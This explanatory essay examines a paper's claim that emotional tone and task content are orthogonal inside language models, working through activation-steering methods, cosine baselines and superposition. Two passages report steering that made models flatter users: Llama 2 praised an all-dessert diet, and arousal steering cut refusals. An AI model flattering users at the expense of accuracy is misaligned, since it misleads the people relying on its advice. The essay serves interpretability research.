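# Are emotional tone and task content orthogonal inside language models? What steering experiments show

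## Background: how a model's emotional tone is steered, and what is claimed

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a developer adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal representation of the text. Researchers have used the technique to make models more or less flattering, to make them write about a topic such as weddings, and to make their answers sound joyful, angry or sad. The interest in emotional tone is largely practical. Chat models tend to sound neutral, and a company that runs a counselling service or a complaints desk may want more warmth.

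In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) present the steering method EmoVec and report that it preserves a model's instruction-following and factual correctness. They infer from this that "emotional tone and task semantics are approximately orthogonal in the latent space", meaning roughly that the directions representing emotional tone inside the model are at right angles to those representing the task. If they are right, a developer could make an assistant warmer or cooler without retesting its accuracy and instruction-following; otherwise, every change of tone also changes the model's competence by an unknown amount and needs its own tests.

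### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the resulting vector at the last token to score every token that could come next.

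*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave an influential account of what happens between a model's input and output. Each token has one running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Its entries at a given moment are the model's activations, and the space of all possible vectors is the activation space, which Yong and colleagues call the latent space.

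Two features of this design make steering possible. First, the layers communicate by addition, so a researcher can also add a vector to the stream. Later layers will process it along with everything else, and it stays in the stream unless one of them cancels it. Second, the individual entries have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It therefore makes sense to look for "joy" in a model as a direction, which may involve all the entries.

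That there are such directions to find is the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, put it informally as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a representation space. Its ancestor is an observation about word vectors from 2013: the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same step leads from male words to female ones in both cases. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a modern version as a formula,

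h = b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … ,

where h is the activation, b a constant offset, each v a direction of length 1 that stands for an interpretable concept, and each c the amount of that concept present in the text. The formula describes the directions as "nearly orthogonal". Near-orthogonality thus enters the picture as part of a theory of how models represent things, before anyone has measured the angle between tone and content in particular.

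*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and evidence for it generalizes poorly, because a direction for gender in one model is no evidence of a direction for anger in another. The survey also finds that many papers assume the hypothesis to justify their tools, including steering vectors.

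### Building an emotion vector

To compute a steering vector for an emotion, researchers have the model respond to each of a set of situations twice, once neutrally and once in the target emotion. They average the activations at a chosen layer over all the tokens of each answer to get one vector per answer, then subtract the neutral vector from the emotional one. Because both answers deal with the same situation, what they share should largely cancel, and the remainder should reflect the emotion. Finally, they average the differences over all the situations to reduce the influence of anything peculiar to one of them.

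A toy model with two numbers per token, instead of thousands, shows the arithmetic. Suppose it answers two customers, one who is asking for a refund and one whose parcel is late.

| Situation | Neutral answer | Warm answer | Warm minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | (4, 1) | (5, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Late parcel | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Average | (3, 0.5) | (3, 2.5) | (0, 2) |

In the first coordinate, the two differences have opposite signs and cancel when averaged. In the second, warmth adds 2 both times, so the average is 2. The emotion vector for warmth is therefore v = (0, 2). People call it a difference of means because subtracting the average neutral answer from the average warm one gives the same result as averaging the differences, as the bottom row shows.

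To steer, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activation h while the model writes a new answer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. If h = (3, 1), then α = 0.5 gives h′ = (3, 2), and α = 3 gives h′ = (3, 7). The effect of a given α depends on the lengths of v and h. Here h has a length of about 3.2. At α = 0.5 the added vector has a length of 1, about a third of h's length, and at α = 3 it has a length of 6, nearly twice h's length. Because the same α can change activations slightly in one model and overwhelm them in another, it helps to state strength relative to the typical length of the activations.

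Research groups use different versions of this method. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) average the activations for a large collection of texts that express an emotion and subtract the average for neutral texts, without pairing them. This takes less work, but angry texts and neutral texts may also differ in subject, and the subtraction does not remove that difference. Yong and colleagues start from pairs, as above, and then process the differences further to remove traces of the situation.

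### Where the method came from

The simplest version used a single pair of words. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model continued a new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with "you are so beautiful". They named the technique activation addition. They also made an early form of the claim that steering preserves performance on tasks it does not target. Adding a vector for weddings hardly changed a model's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge prompts, though they noted that they had not examined the effect on reasoning.

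A single pair of words gives a noisy sample, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. EmoVec takes its extraction method from this work, although Panickssery and colleagues wanted to change the model's conduct more than its style. One of their vectors was for sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. When asked about a plan to eat nothing but dessert, Llama 2 called it a great idea with the vector added, and declined to recommend the diet on health grounds with the vector subtracted. The arithmetic is the same as for an emotion vector, and here it reversed the advice. So if emotion vectors leave the content of an answer unchanged, the reason must lie in emotion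 or in how carefully the vector was built, because adding a vector can change content.

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) made emotion a target in its own right in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. They sorted about 5,000 Reddit comments into six basic emotions and ran them through the model Alpaca-7B. To get a "style vector" for each emotion, they took its average activation and subtracted the average for all the others. Steered towards joy and asked how to respond to a rude customer, the model apologised and offered a quick solution. Steered towards anger, it offered help on condition that the customer showed some respect. Both replies offer help, but the apology and the demand for respect arguably make them different in content as well as tone.

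Konen and colleagues also tried 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and found that steering barely changed the emotion in the answers. This shows that a bare fact leaves little room for emotion. It isn't evidence that steering leaves facts intact, because they scored the answers for emotion, not accuracy. Their examples of failure are better evidence of how steering affects content. When they steered too strongly towards sadness, the description of a fictional character became the word "sadly" repeated over and over. A vector for positive sentiment, computed from restaurant reviews, also introduced food. Asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the steered model wrote about a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a great variety of flavours at dinner. They attribute this to the subject matter of the reviews.

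### Right angles, and two kinds of separation

The food in the 1980 answer came along because the vector for "positive" pointed partly towards restaurants. The usual measure of such an overlap is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b, multiply their entries pair by pair, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 for vectors at a right angle, which are called orthogonal. "Approximately orthogonal" means the result is close to 0.

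Suppose that the first coordinate in the toy model, the direction (1, 0), tracks how large a refund the answer offers. The warmth vector (0, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0 with this direction, so adding it doesn't change the refund. If the developer had used only the refund pair from the table, whose difference is (1, 2), the cosine similarity would be about 0.45. Adding that vector once to h = (3, 1) gives (4, 3), so the answer becomes warmer, but the refund also rises from 3 to 4, which the developer didn't intend. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal of "lossless" control, in which independent concepts all have orthogonal directions, and argue that real models rarely meet it.

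Geometric separation is the claim that the directions for tone and for task content are approximately orthogonal. Developers mostly care about behavioural separation, the claim that changing the tone leaves measured performance on the task unchanged. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they require very different tests, as an everyday request shows.

A shop asks its assistant to email a customer whose kettle arrived broken. The email should confirm a £40 refund, give 14 March as the last day for returning the kettle, and stay under 80 words. A model steered to be cold might write that the shop will refund £40 if it receives the kettle by 14 March. A model steered to be warm might first apologise for the broken kettle and express pleasure at putting things right, then give the same sum and date. Geometric separation would mean that the vector for warmth has a cosine similarity near 0 with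 whatever directions represent the amount, the deadline, the decision to pay and the word limit. Researchers can test this without generating any emails, but they need to find those content directions, which is much harder than finding one for warmth. Behavioural separation would mean that, over several hundred such requests, the warm emails get the sum and date right as often as the cold ones, keep to the word limit as often, and promise no refunds that the shop's policy rules out. Researchers can test this by marking the emails against a fixed scheme, without measuring any vectors.

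Either kind of separation can occur without the other. Sun and colleagues computed two axes of emotion in three models, one for valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and one for arousal (from calm to excited), and found both nearly orthogonal to the direction associated with refusing a request. Steering along these axes still changed refusal. Higher arousal made the models refuse less and flatter more, while random directions had a much weaker effect or none. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens because words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", belong to the calm and unpleasant region, so a push towards excitement makes them less likely. If that is right, the shop's emails to customers who are not entitled to a refund are most at risk, because a correct reply needs those words.

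A warmth vector might also overlap with content and still leave every test score unchanged. The push may have been too weak to matter, a later layer may have cancelled the unwanted part, or the questions may have been too easy to reveal the damage. This matters for EmoVec because Yong and colleagues infer geometry from behaviour. They conclude that tone and task are approximately orthogonal because the steered answers still followed instructions and stayed correct. For the shop, the behavioural result would be enough if it covered every email the assistant will ever write, but no test does. Orthogonality is attractive because it would give a reason to expect the same result on requests that nobody has tried.

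## EmoVec: the experiment behind the claim

EmoVec extends the standard method with a clean-up step for the emotion vectors and a small network that can adjust the steering to suit the conversation. Yong and colleagues published the method in August 2026. They tested it on eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) in three chat models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and a larger one that they list as Qwen2.5-70B-Instruct.

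### Scenarios, pairs and vectors

The experiment uses 1,280 short scenarios, 160 for each emotion. Yong and colleagues drew on three existing collections of social norms and everyday situations, had a language model expand each item into a scenario with a question and a target emotion, and filtered the results by hand. Each scenario had to evoke its emotion without naming it. In the one they print in full, one partner has spent much of a couple's emergency fund without asking the other. The target emotion is anger, and the question is "how do you feel inside?" They used half of the scenarios to compute the vectors and the other half to test them.

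A reply to that question is mostly a statement of feeling and contains few facts, so if steering turns "I feel let down" into "I feel furious", it changes the content along with the tone. The email about the broken kettle must get a sum, a deadline and a word limit right, so it can contain errors that a description of feelings can't. To the extent that the other questions resemble the printed one, the scenarios test emotional range well but only weakly test whether task content survives.

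To build the pairs, each model answered the extraction scenarios under two instructions. One was to give "factual, objective, and concise statements only", and the other was to use emotion words, descriptive phrases and figurative language. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the neutral answer was neutral enough and the emotional one emotional enough. The instructions differ in brevity and imagery as well as emotion. Averaging cancelled the unwanted differences in the toy example, but here the emotional answers lean towards imagery in every pair, so that difference remains in the average.

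After the clean-up, each emotion has a vector of length 1. Yong and colleagues multiply it by a strength α of 5, 10 or 50, so α is the length of the added vector, and add it to the final-layer activations for every token the model writes. They don't give the typical length of the activations at that layer, so a reader can't tell whether 50 is a large change, or whether it is equally large in all three models.

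They chose the final layer based on a preliminary test. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and found that accuracy rose sharply from the middle layers and levelled off over the last third. But the classifiers were trained to distinguish social-media posts by depressed users from posts by other people, so the test shows where signs of depression are easy to read, and the same may or may not hold for joy or trust. A plateau over the last third also gives no particular reason to prefer the very last layer, and that choice matters a good deal for the claim about orthogonality.

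### Emotion scores against preserved meaning

For each test scenario, the models wrote five answers without steering and five at each steering strength. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored how strongly each answer expressed the target emotion, from 0 to 100. For Qwen2.5-7B only, Yong and colleagues also compared the steered answers with the unsteered ones. They used Sentence-BERT, a small network that turns a text into a vector, to compute the cosine similarity between the two answers. They also used GPT-4o to judge how far the steered answer kept the intent and factual content of the unsteered one.

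| Strength α | Emotion score | Sentence-BERT similarity | GPT-4o consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69.54 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 72.50 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.19 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.19 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The emotion scores of the other two models rose by similar amounts, from 70.49 to 82.57 for Llama and from 71.33 to 85.73 for the larger Qwen. Scores for single emotions did not rise as steadily. Llama's disgust score rose from 51.33 to 61.60 at α = 5, fell to 54.21 at α = 10 and rose to 63.08 at α = 50. The larger Qwen's trust score ended 0.1 points below where it started.

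This is a respectable result for moderate steering. At α = 10, the emotion score of Qwen2.5-7B rose by more than six points without retraining, while GPT-4o still rated the consistency of meaning at 86.9. But the average unsteered answer was already in the 61 to 80 range, which the judge's scale defines as strong and vivid expression. The experiment therefore mostly shows emotional answers becoming more emotional, whereas a company that wants warmer replies to complaints would be starting from much flatter text.

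At α = 50, the emotion score rose by nearly fifteen points and consistency fell to 76.8. Yong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between emotional intensity and fidelity to the original meaning. There would be no obvious reason for this trade-off if tone and content were separate, although a large enough steering vector can damage an answer whatever its direction. Yong and colleagues report no control using a random vector of the same length, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the vector's size alone.

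The similarity of exactly 1.000 in the table's first row is what you get from comparing an answer with itself. Two separate unsteered answers to the same question will usually differ, because the models drew each token at random from the most likely candidates, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the draw is). A steered answer therefore differs from an unsteered one because of both the added vector and random sampling, and the table gives no way to separate the two effects. The right baseline would be the similarity between two independent unsteered answers, which is missing.

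Other work gives a rough idea of how similar answers might be from resampling alone. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from many models. With unsteered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the table, the answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.9 for only 31 of the 100 requests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average over all requests was about 0.81. Hao (2026), in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, had four OpenAI models reply 100 times to each of 61 chat messages, and a model's replies to the same message had a mean similarity of between 0.72 and 0.80. These figures can't simply replace the 1.000, because both studies used different prompts and a different encoder, and Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes answers more varied. But they make it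 quite possible that resampling alone would produce a similarity of 0.918. In that case, steering at α = 5 caused no loss that this measure can detect, and the flawed baseline made EmoVec look worse than it is.

Comparisons between the steered rows are safer because they all contain the same randomness, so the fall from 0.918 at α = 5 to 0.801 at α = 50 must come mainly from the vector. The effect on task content is less clear. A sentence encoder reacts to tone as well as to facts, so some of the fall may be the intended change in tone. The encoder may also miss the errors that matter most, since an email with the wrong return date is almost the same text as one with the right date.

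Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the highest-scoring token, easily avoids this randomness. *Fusion Steering* (2025) and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) both use it, so a difference between two answers can be attributed to steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also includes a run at α = 0 as a control. Yong and colleagues could also have kept the random draws and compared their five unsteered answers with one another.

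### The counselling test and the sentence about orthogonality

The second experiment is closer to real use. Yong and colleagues took 500 questions from CPsyCounD, a collection of Chinese counselling dialogues, and used the small network, which they call an adapter, to select the emotion and strength for each one. The adapter sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length, so here the push does scale with the model. A language model then scored the answers from 0 to 100.

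| Model | Emotional richness | Semantic completeness | Professionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, unsteered | 58.33 | 76.24 | 75.43 |
| Llama3.1-8B, steered | 69.71 | 76.20 | 76.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 66.13 | 85.04 | 80.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, steered | 78.79 | 84.54 | 81.39 |

Emotional richness rose by 11 to 13 points while completeness hardly changed, which is their best evidence for behavioural separation. The steered Qwen2.5-7B also matched the emotional richness score of Gemini 2.5 Flash (78.75), a much stronger Google model.

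The flat completeness ratings are still evidence about something narrower than correctness. The judge's instructions define semantic completeness as being coherent, well structured and responsive to the client's main concerns. They mention accuracy only in covering those concerns, and the judge had no answer key. Yong and colleagues also designed the adapter to hold emotion back in objective contexts and to prevent what they call "semantic collapse". If it works as intended, some of the content was preserved because steering was weak where facts were at stake. They don't report the strengths it set, so we can't tell how strong the steering was when completeness stayed flat.

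The orthogonality claim comes next, in a short case analysis. A user writes that life has become meaningless and that every day is the same. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B replies that boredom with routine is common but may harm mental health if it persists, then introduces some suggestions. With steering, it replies that this sounds exhausting, that many people go through such periods, and that "it does not mean there is something wrong with you". Yong and colleagues observe that steering shifted the model towards words that fit the emotion, such as "exhausting" and "empty", while keeping the guidance coherent. They add in a one-sentence paragraph that steering "preserves instruction-following and factual correctness", and take this to suggest that tone and task are "approximately orthogonal".

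In the printed example, however, the unsteered reply warns that the feelings could become harmful, while the steered one says that nothing is wrong. For someone who finds life meaningless, that is arguably a difference in content. Both replies are cut off partway, though, so the steered one may go on to give advice.

Besides this example, Yong and colleagues offer little support for either half of the sentence. They report no benchmark of instruction-following, such as how often answers keep to a word limit, and no results on factual questions with known answers. They also did not measure the angle between an emotion vector and any direction that represents task content. The closest evidence is GPT-4o's rating of how consistent a steered answer is with an unsteered one, but the unsteered answer may itself be wrong, and the rating fell as steering got stronger.

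Human ratings of preserved meaning would have helped, and the description of the method calls for three annotators to provide them. But the reported results come from two annotators, who rated ten answers per emotion for emotional expressiveness only. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.752 with GPT-4o's scores (0.574 for sadness), which is decent support for the emotion scores but doesn't show whether the answers kept their meaning.

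### A vector with no layers after it

The inference to orthogonality would be doubtful even if the missing benchmarks existed and steered answers passed them all, because of where EmoVec adds its vector.

A transformer keeps one output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a candidate's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the scoring, adding αv to the activation h changes the score of a candidate w, whose output vector is u, as follows:

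score(w) = u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

The first term is the score the model would have given the word without steering. The second raises or lowers that score by an amount that depends on the word but not on the conversation. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that the output vectors nearest to a steering vector often belong to words related to its concept, so a joy vector would tend to favour joyful words. No later layer processes the change. When the model moves on to the next token, the change reaches its layers only through the word it led the model to choose.

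Steering could preserve facts without any orthogonality, as some invented scores for the kettle email show. Suppose the model has written "a refund of £" and gives "40" a score of 20 and "50" a score of 12. Suppose also that the warmth vector overlaps with content, so that at α = 10 it adds 3 to "50" and nothing to "40". The scores are now 20 and 15, and the email almost certainly still offers £40. At the start of the email, "Your" had a score of 15 and "Sorry" 14, so adding 3 to "Sorry" puts it ahead, and the email opens with an apology. The tone changed because "Your" led by only 1 point, while the sum stayed the same because "40" led by 8. Yet the vector isn't orthogonal to the direction that separates "50" from "40". At α = 50 the same overlap adds 15 to "50", which now scores 27, and the email offers the customer £10 too much.

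In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) studied last-layer vectors in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that EmoVec uses, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of another. They trained the vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, not to convey emotion, but the path from the last layer to the output is the same. They found that such a vector acts like a word substitution, raising the scores of the tokens it aligns with without changing the earlier computation. In the Qwen model, it mainly raised the score of "To" as the first word of an answer.

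Their next result shows why this doesn't guarantee that the content is preserved. When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and placed "To" at the start of each answer, the Qwen model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The opening word affected the rest of the answer because a model generates each word based on the text it has already written. In the same way, if a warmth vector makes an email begin with "Of course!", the model may well go on to grant a refund that the shop's policy rules out.

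Two further experiments suggest that late in a model, steering vectors promote particular words more than meanings. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses vectors to make a model call one software tool instead of another. At the last layer, a vector was much less effective without the part that lay along the output direction of the tool's name. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed a vector from multiple-choice questions and then reassigned the letters A, B and C to different answers. Adding the vector pushed the model towards the old letters more than towards the answers they had stood for, mainly at later layers.

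If EmoVec works this way, its results may not carry over to vectors added in the middle of a model, which many layers still have to process. Sinii and colleagues compared how vectors added at the last layer and at earlier layers shift the final activation of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The earlier-layer vectors all shifted it in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but the similarity between their shifts and the last-layer vector's was only about 0.21.

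### What the clean-up removes

A vector that had lost every trace of the situation might be expected to leave content alone, so the clean-up matters to the claim as well. Yong and colleagues give it as a series of equations. Write d for the difference between the emotional and the neutral answer to one scenario. The steps are:

1. For each emotion, average d over its scenarios. Call the result m.
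2. Subtract this average from each difference: d′ = d − m.
3. Pool the d′ of all eight emotions, find the k directions along which they vary most (by principal component analysis), and subtract from each d′ its component along those directions.
4. For each emotion, find the direction along which what is left varies most, and use it as the emotion vector v.

The problem is that the second step subtracts the average m, which is the difference of means that the standard method uses to steer. Yong and colleagues describe what remains as "the noise induced by scenario specific semantics", yet they look for the emotion there in the later steps.

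The toy example with the two customers shows what happens when k = 1. The first coordinate stood for the size of the refund and the second for warmth.

| Step | Refund | Late parcel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm minus neutral, d | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| After subtracting the average, d′ | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After removing the main direction of variation, (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

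Warmth disappears in the second row. Without the third step, the procedure would return (1, 0), the direction for refund size, as the main direction of variation. The third step leaves no variation to find. In a real model, with thousands of coordinates and many scenarios, some variation would remain, but it would be variation between scenarios, not the shift they share.

The printed equations also conflict with one of the paper's plots, which shows the cleaned differences in two dimensions. The eight emotions appear as compact, well-separated clusters that run from anger and disgust at one end to joy and trust at the other. Under the equations, however, the differences for every emotion average to zero after the second step, and the third step preserves that average because it only subtracts components along fixed directions. The plot is a projection onto two directions, which also preserves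 the zero average, so all eight clusters should be centred on the same point and overlap.

The equations could still produce a usable vector in one way. Some angry answers are angrier than others, so the differences for anger may vary along the anger direction even after the average is removed. The fourth step could pick up that variation, provided the third step hadn't already removed it. But the resulting vector could point either towards anger or away from it, because a direction of greatest variation fits the data equally well when reversed, and Yong and colleagues give no rule for choosing between the two.

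Since the emotion scores rose almost everywhere, the program Yong and colleagues ran probably differs from the equations they printed. It might use the centred differences only to find the directions of scenario noise, then remove those directions from the original average m. In the toy example, this leaves the warmth vector, (0, 2), intact. It would also allow separate clusters in the plot. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) describes another workable method, in which each situation comes in six emotional variants and the researchers subtract the average of the six. This cancels the situation and keeps what distinguishes the emotions. EmoVec's scenarios have one target emotion each, so its data don't allow quite the same subtraction. The code linked on GitHub could not be reached to check which version was used, so the argument here concerns only the printed equations.

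An ablation comparing steering with the cleaned-up vector to steering with the plain average m would show whether the clean-up helps. According to the abstract, ablation studies confirm its value, but the results include no such comparison.

Even a corrected clean-up would not show how a model arranges tone and content, because it makes the emotion vector orthogonal to the k removed directions by construction, whatever the model. Those directions describe how the effect of the emotional instruction varied between scenarios. They do not represent the task, because whatever the two answers in a pair share, such as a sum of money, has already cancelled out. The emotion vector can therefore be orthogonal to all of them and still overlap with the direction for a refund.

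## What orthogonality between two directions does and does not guarantee

Suppose someone measured the cosine similarity between the joy vector and a direction for the size of a refund in Qwen2.5-7B, which the EmoVec paper does not do. If they got 0.02, the angle would be about 89 degrees. This would not be good evidence that tone and content are separate, because the model's residual stream has 3,584 entries per token, and two random vectors with that many entries would usually be about as close to a right angle.

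### Right angles by default

If we rotate the coordinates so that a fixed direction lies along the first axis, its cosine similarity with a random vector of length 1 is the first entry of that vector. The squares of the vector's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d and a typical entry has a size of about 1/√d. That is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.017 in 3,584 dimensions, where about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.033 and 0.033.

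A cosine of 0.02 is therefore what one would expect if training had done nothing to keep joy and refunds apart. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply to Park and colleagues, concludes that a cosine must be clearly smaller than 1/√d to be evidence of what a model has learned. A single pair can't easily provide that evidence, since about one random pair in ten has a cosine within 0.002 of zero. Better evidence would be many emotion vectors and many content directions whose cosines cluster more tightly around zero than chance would predict.

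A cosine of 0.1 is six times the typical chance value, even though most people would call it approximately orthogonal. At a strength of 50, the highest that Yong and colleagues used, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 with the refund direction moves the activation 5 units along it, compared with less than 1 unit for a chance-sized overlap.

Real activations violate the assumption above that vectors point in every direction equally often. They are anisotropic, meaning they cluster along a few directions, and one cause is a large component that they all share. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found average cosines of 0.69 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.85 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.99 in Gemma-3-1B across 20 neutral factual sentences. For example, the toy activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once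 the shared (10, 0) is subtracted. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore subtracts a baseline, computed from unrelated questions, before comparing models. That baseline exceeds 0.90 in several Qwen models.

A difference of means removes the component that both averages share, but it can give the resulting vectors a new shared component. Jeong's experiment subtracts the same neutral average n from every emotion's average, so every emotion vector contains −n. Even if n and the averages for two emotions are mutually orthogonal and equally long, the two differences have a cosine of 0.5. So the cosine of +0.32 that Jeong found between happy and sad in the small model SmolLM2 doesn't prove that the model represents them as similar. The cosine also depends on the layer. The 20 emotion vectors had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another at SmolLM2's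 middle layer and 0.93 at the last, which is where EmoVec adds its vectors.

Activations also use only some of the available dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the updates a single layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between neighbouring layers' updates for different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the 0.016 that the formula gives for 4,096 dimensions. Anyone who measures the angle between tone and content needs a baseline of this kind, from the same model, layer and procedure. One way to get it would be to shuffle the emotion labels on the texts, recompute the "emotion vectors" and measure the angles again.

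### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, as Gao and colleagues point out in their work on steering. A model with 3,584 dimensions presumably has to keep track of far more concepts than that, so they probably can't all be exactly orthogonal. But the number of nearly orthogonal directions a space can hold grows exponentially with d. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition.

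"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network placed the two most important ones at a right angle and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0.31, so when one feature is present, its neighbour also appears slightly present. A nonlinear step can filter out a false reading of that size if few features are present at once.

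In a large model the false readings are smaller but there are more of them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that if k features are present and each disturbs the measurement of another by at most μ, the total error is at most kμ. They prove that the number of dimensions a model needs to keep this error small grows roughly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A model can therefore store a vast number of features as long as each text uses few of them. But steering makes one feature much stronger than it would be in ordinary text, and the false readings it causes grow in proportion.

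Because nearly every text has a tone, theory gives some reason to expect tone to have one of the cleaner directions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones have to share. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that toy models avoid overlap between features that often occur together but tolerate it between features that rarely do. By that logic, warmth should be well separated from apologies, which very often accompany it, but perhaps less well from a flat refusal under clause 7 of the shop's terms. Steering a complaints desk towards warmth produces unusual combinations like a warm refusal.

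### The angle depends on the inner product

Cosine similarity uses the dot product, which is only one of many inner products, and each defines its own angles. Park and colleagues showed that training does not single out the dot product. A model's next-word probabilities depend only on the dot products between the final activation and the words' output vectors. Doubling one coordinate in all the output vectors and halving it in all the final activations leaves every probability the same but changes the angles between output vectors.

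They therefore looked for an inner product that respects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other, as language and gender can: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one under which the directions for any two such concepts are orthogonal. To find one, they assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly chosen word is French tells you almost nothing about its gender. This led them to

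⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe, called whitening: rescale the space so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction, then take the ordinary dot product.

Suppose the first and second coordinates of the output vectors vary independently, and the first has twice the standard deviation of the second. Whitening then halves the first coordinate relative to the second.

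| Pair of vectors | Ordinary cosine | Cosine under the causal inner product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | −0.6 |
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 0.6 | 0 |

The choice between the ordinary dot product and the causal inner product also matters in real models. In LLaMA-2-7B, Park and colleagues found that most separable concepts were close to orthogonal by either measure. Exceptions included the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which overlapped with many others under the ordinary dot product but much less under the causal one. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product gave angles that reflected meaning.

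But the causal inner product may make almost everything orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the method to words for joy and sadness, which we would expect to point in opposite directions, and finds them nearly uncorrelated. It gets the same result for nonsense categories, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and for random output vectors that never went through training. Whitening spreads the vocabulary out as evenly as the dimensions allow, and vectors spread out in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal by chance. Finding that joy is orthogonal to a task topic such as refunds is therefore weak evidence that the model separates tone from content.

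Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim of orthogonality should state which changes of coordinates it should hold under. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve right angles, but uneven stretching does not. All three preserve the value of a linear read-out, which is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, w · h, such as the output of a simple classifier or the difference between two words' scores. If a change of coordinates stretches the activations, the weights shrink to match, so the sum stays the same.

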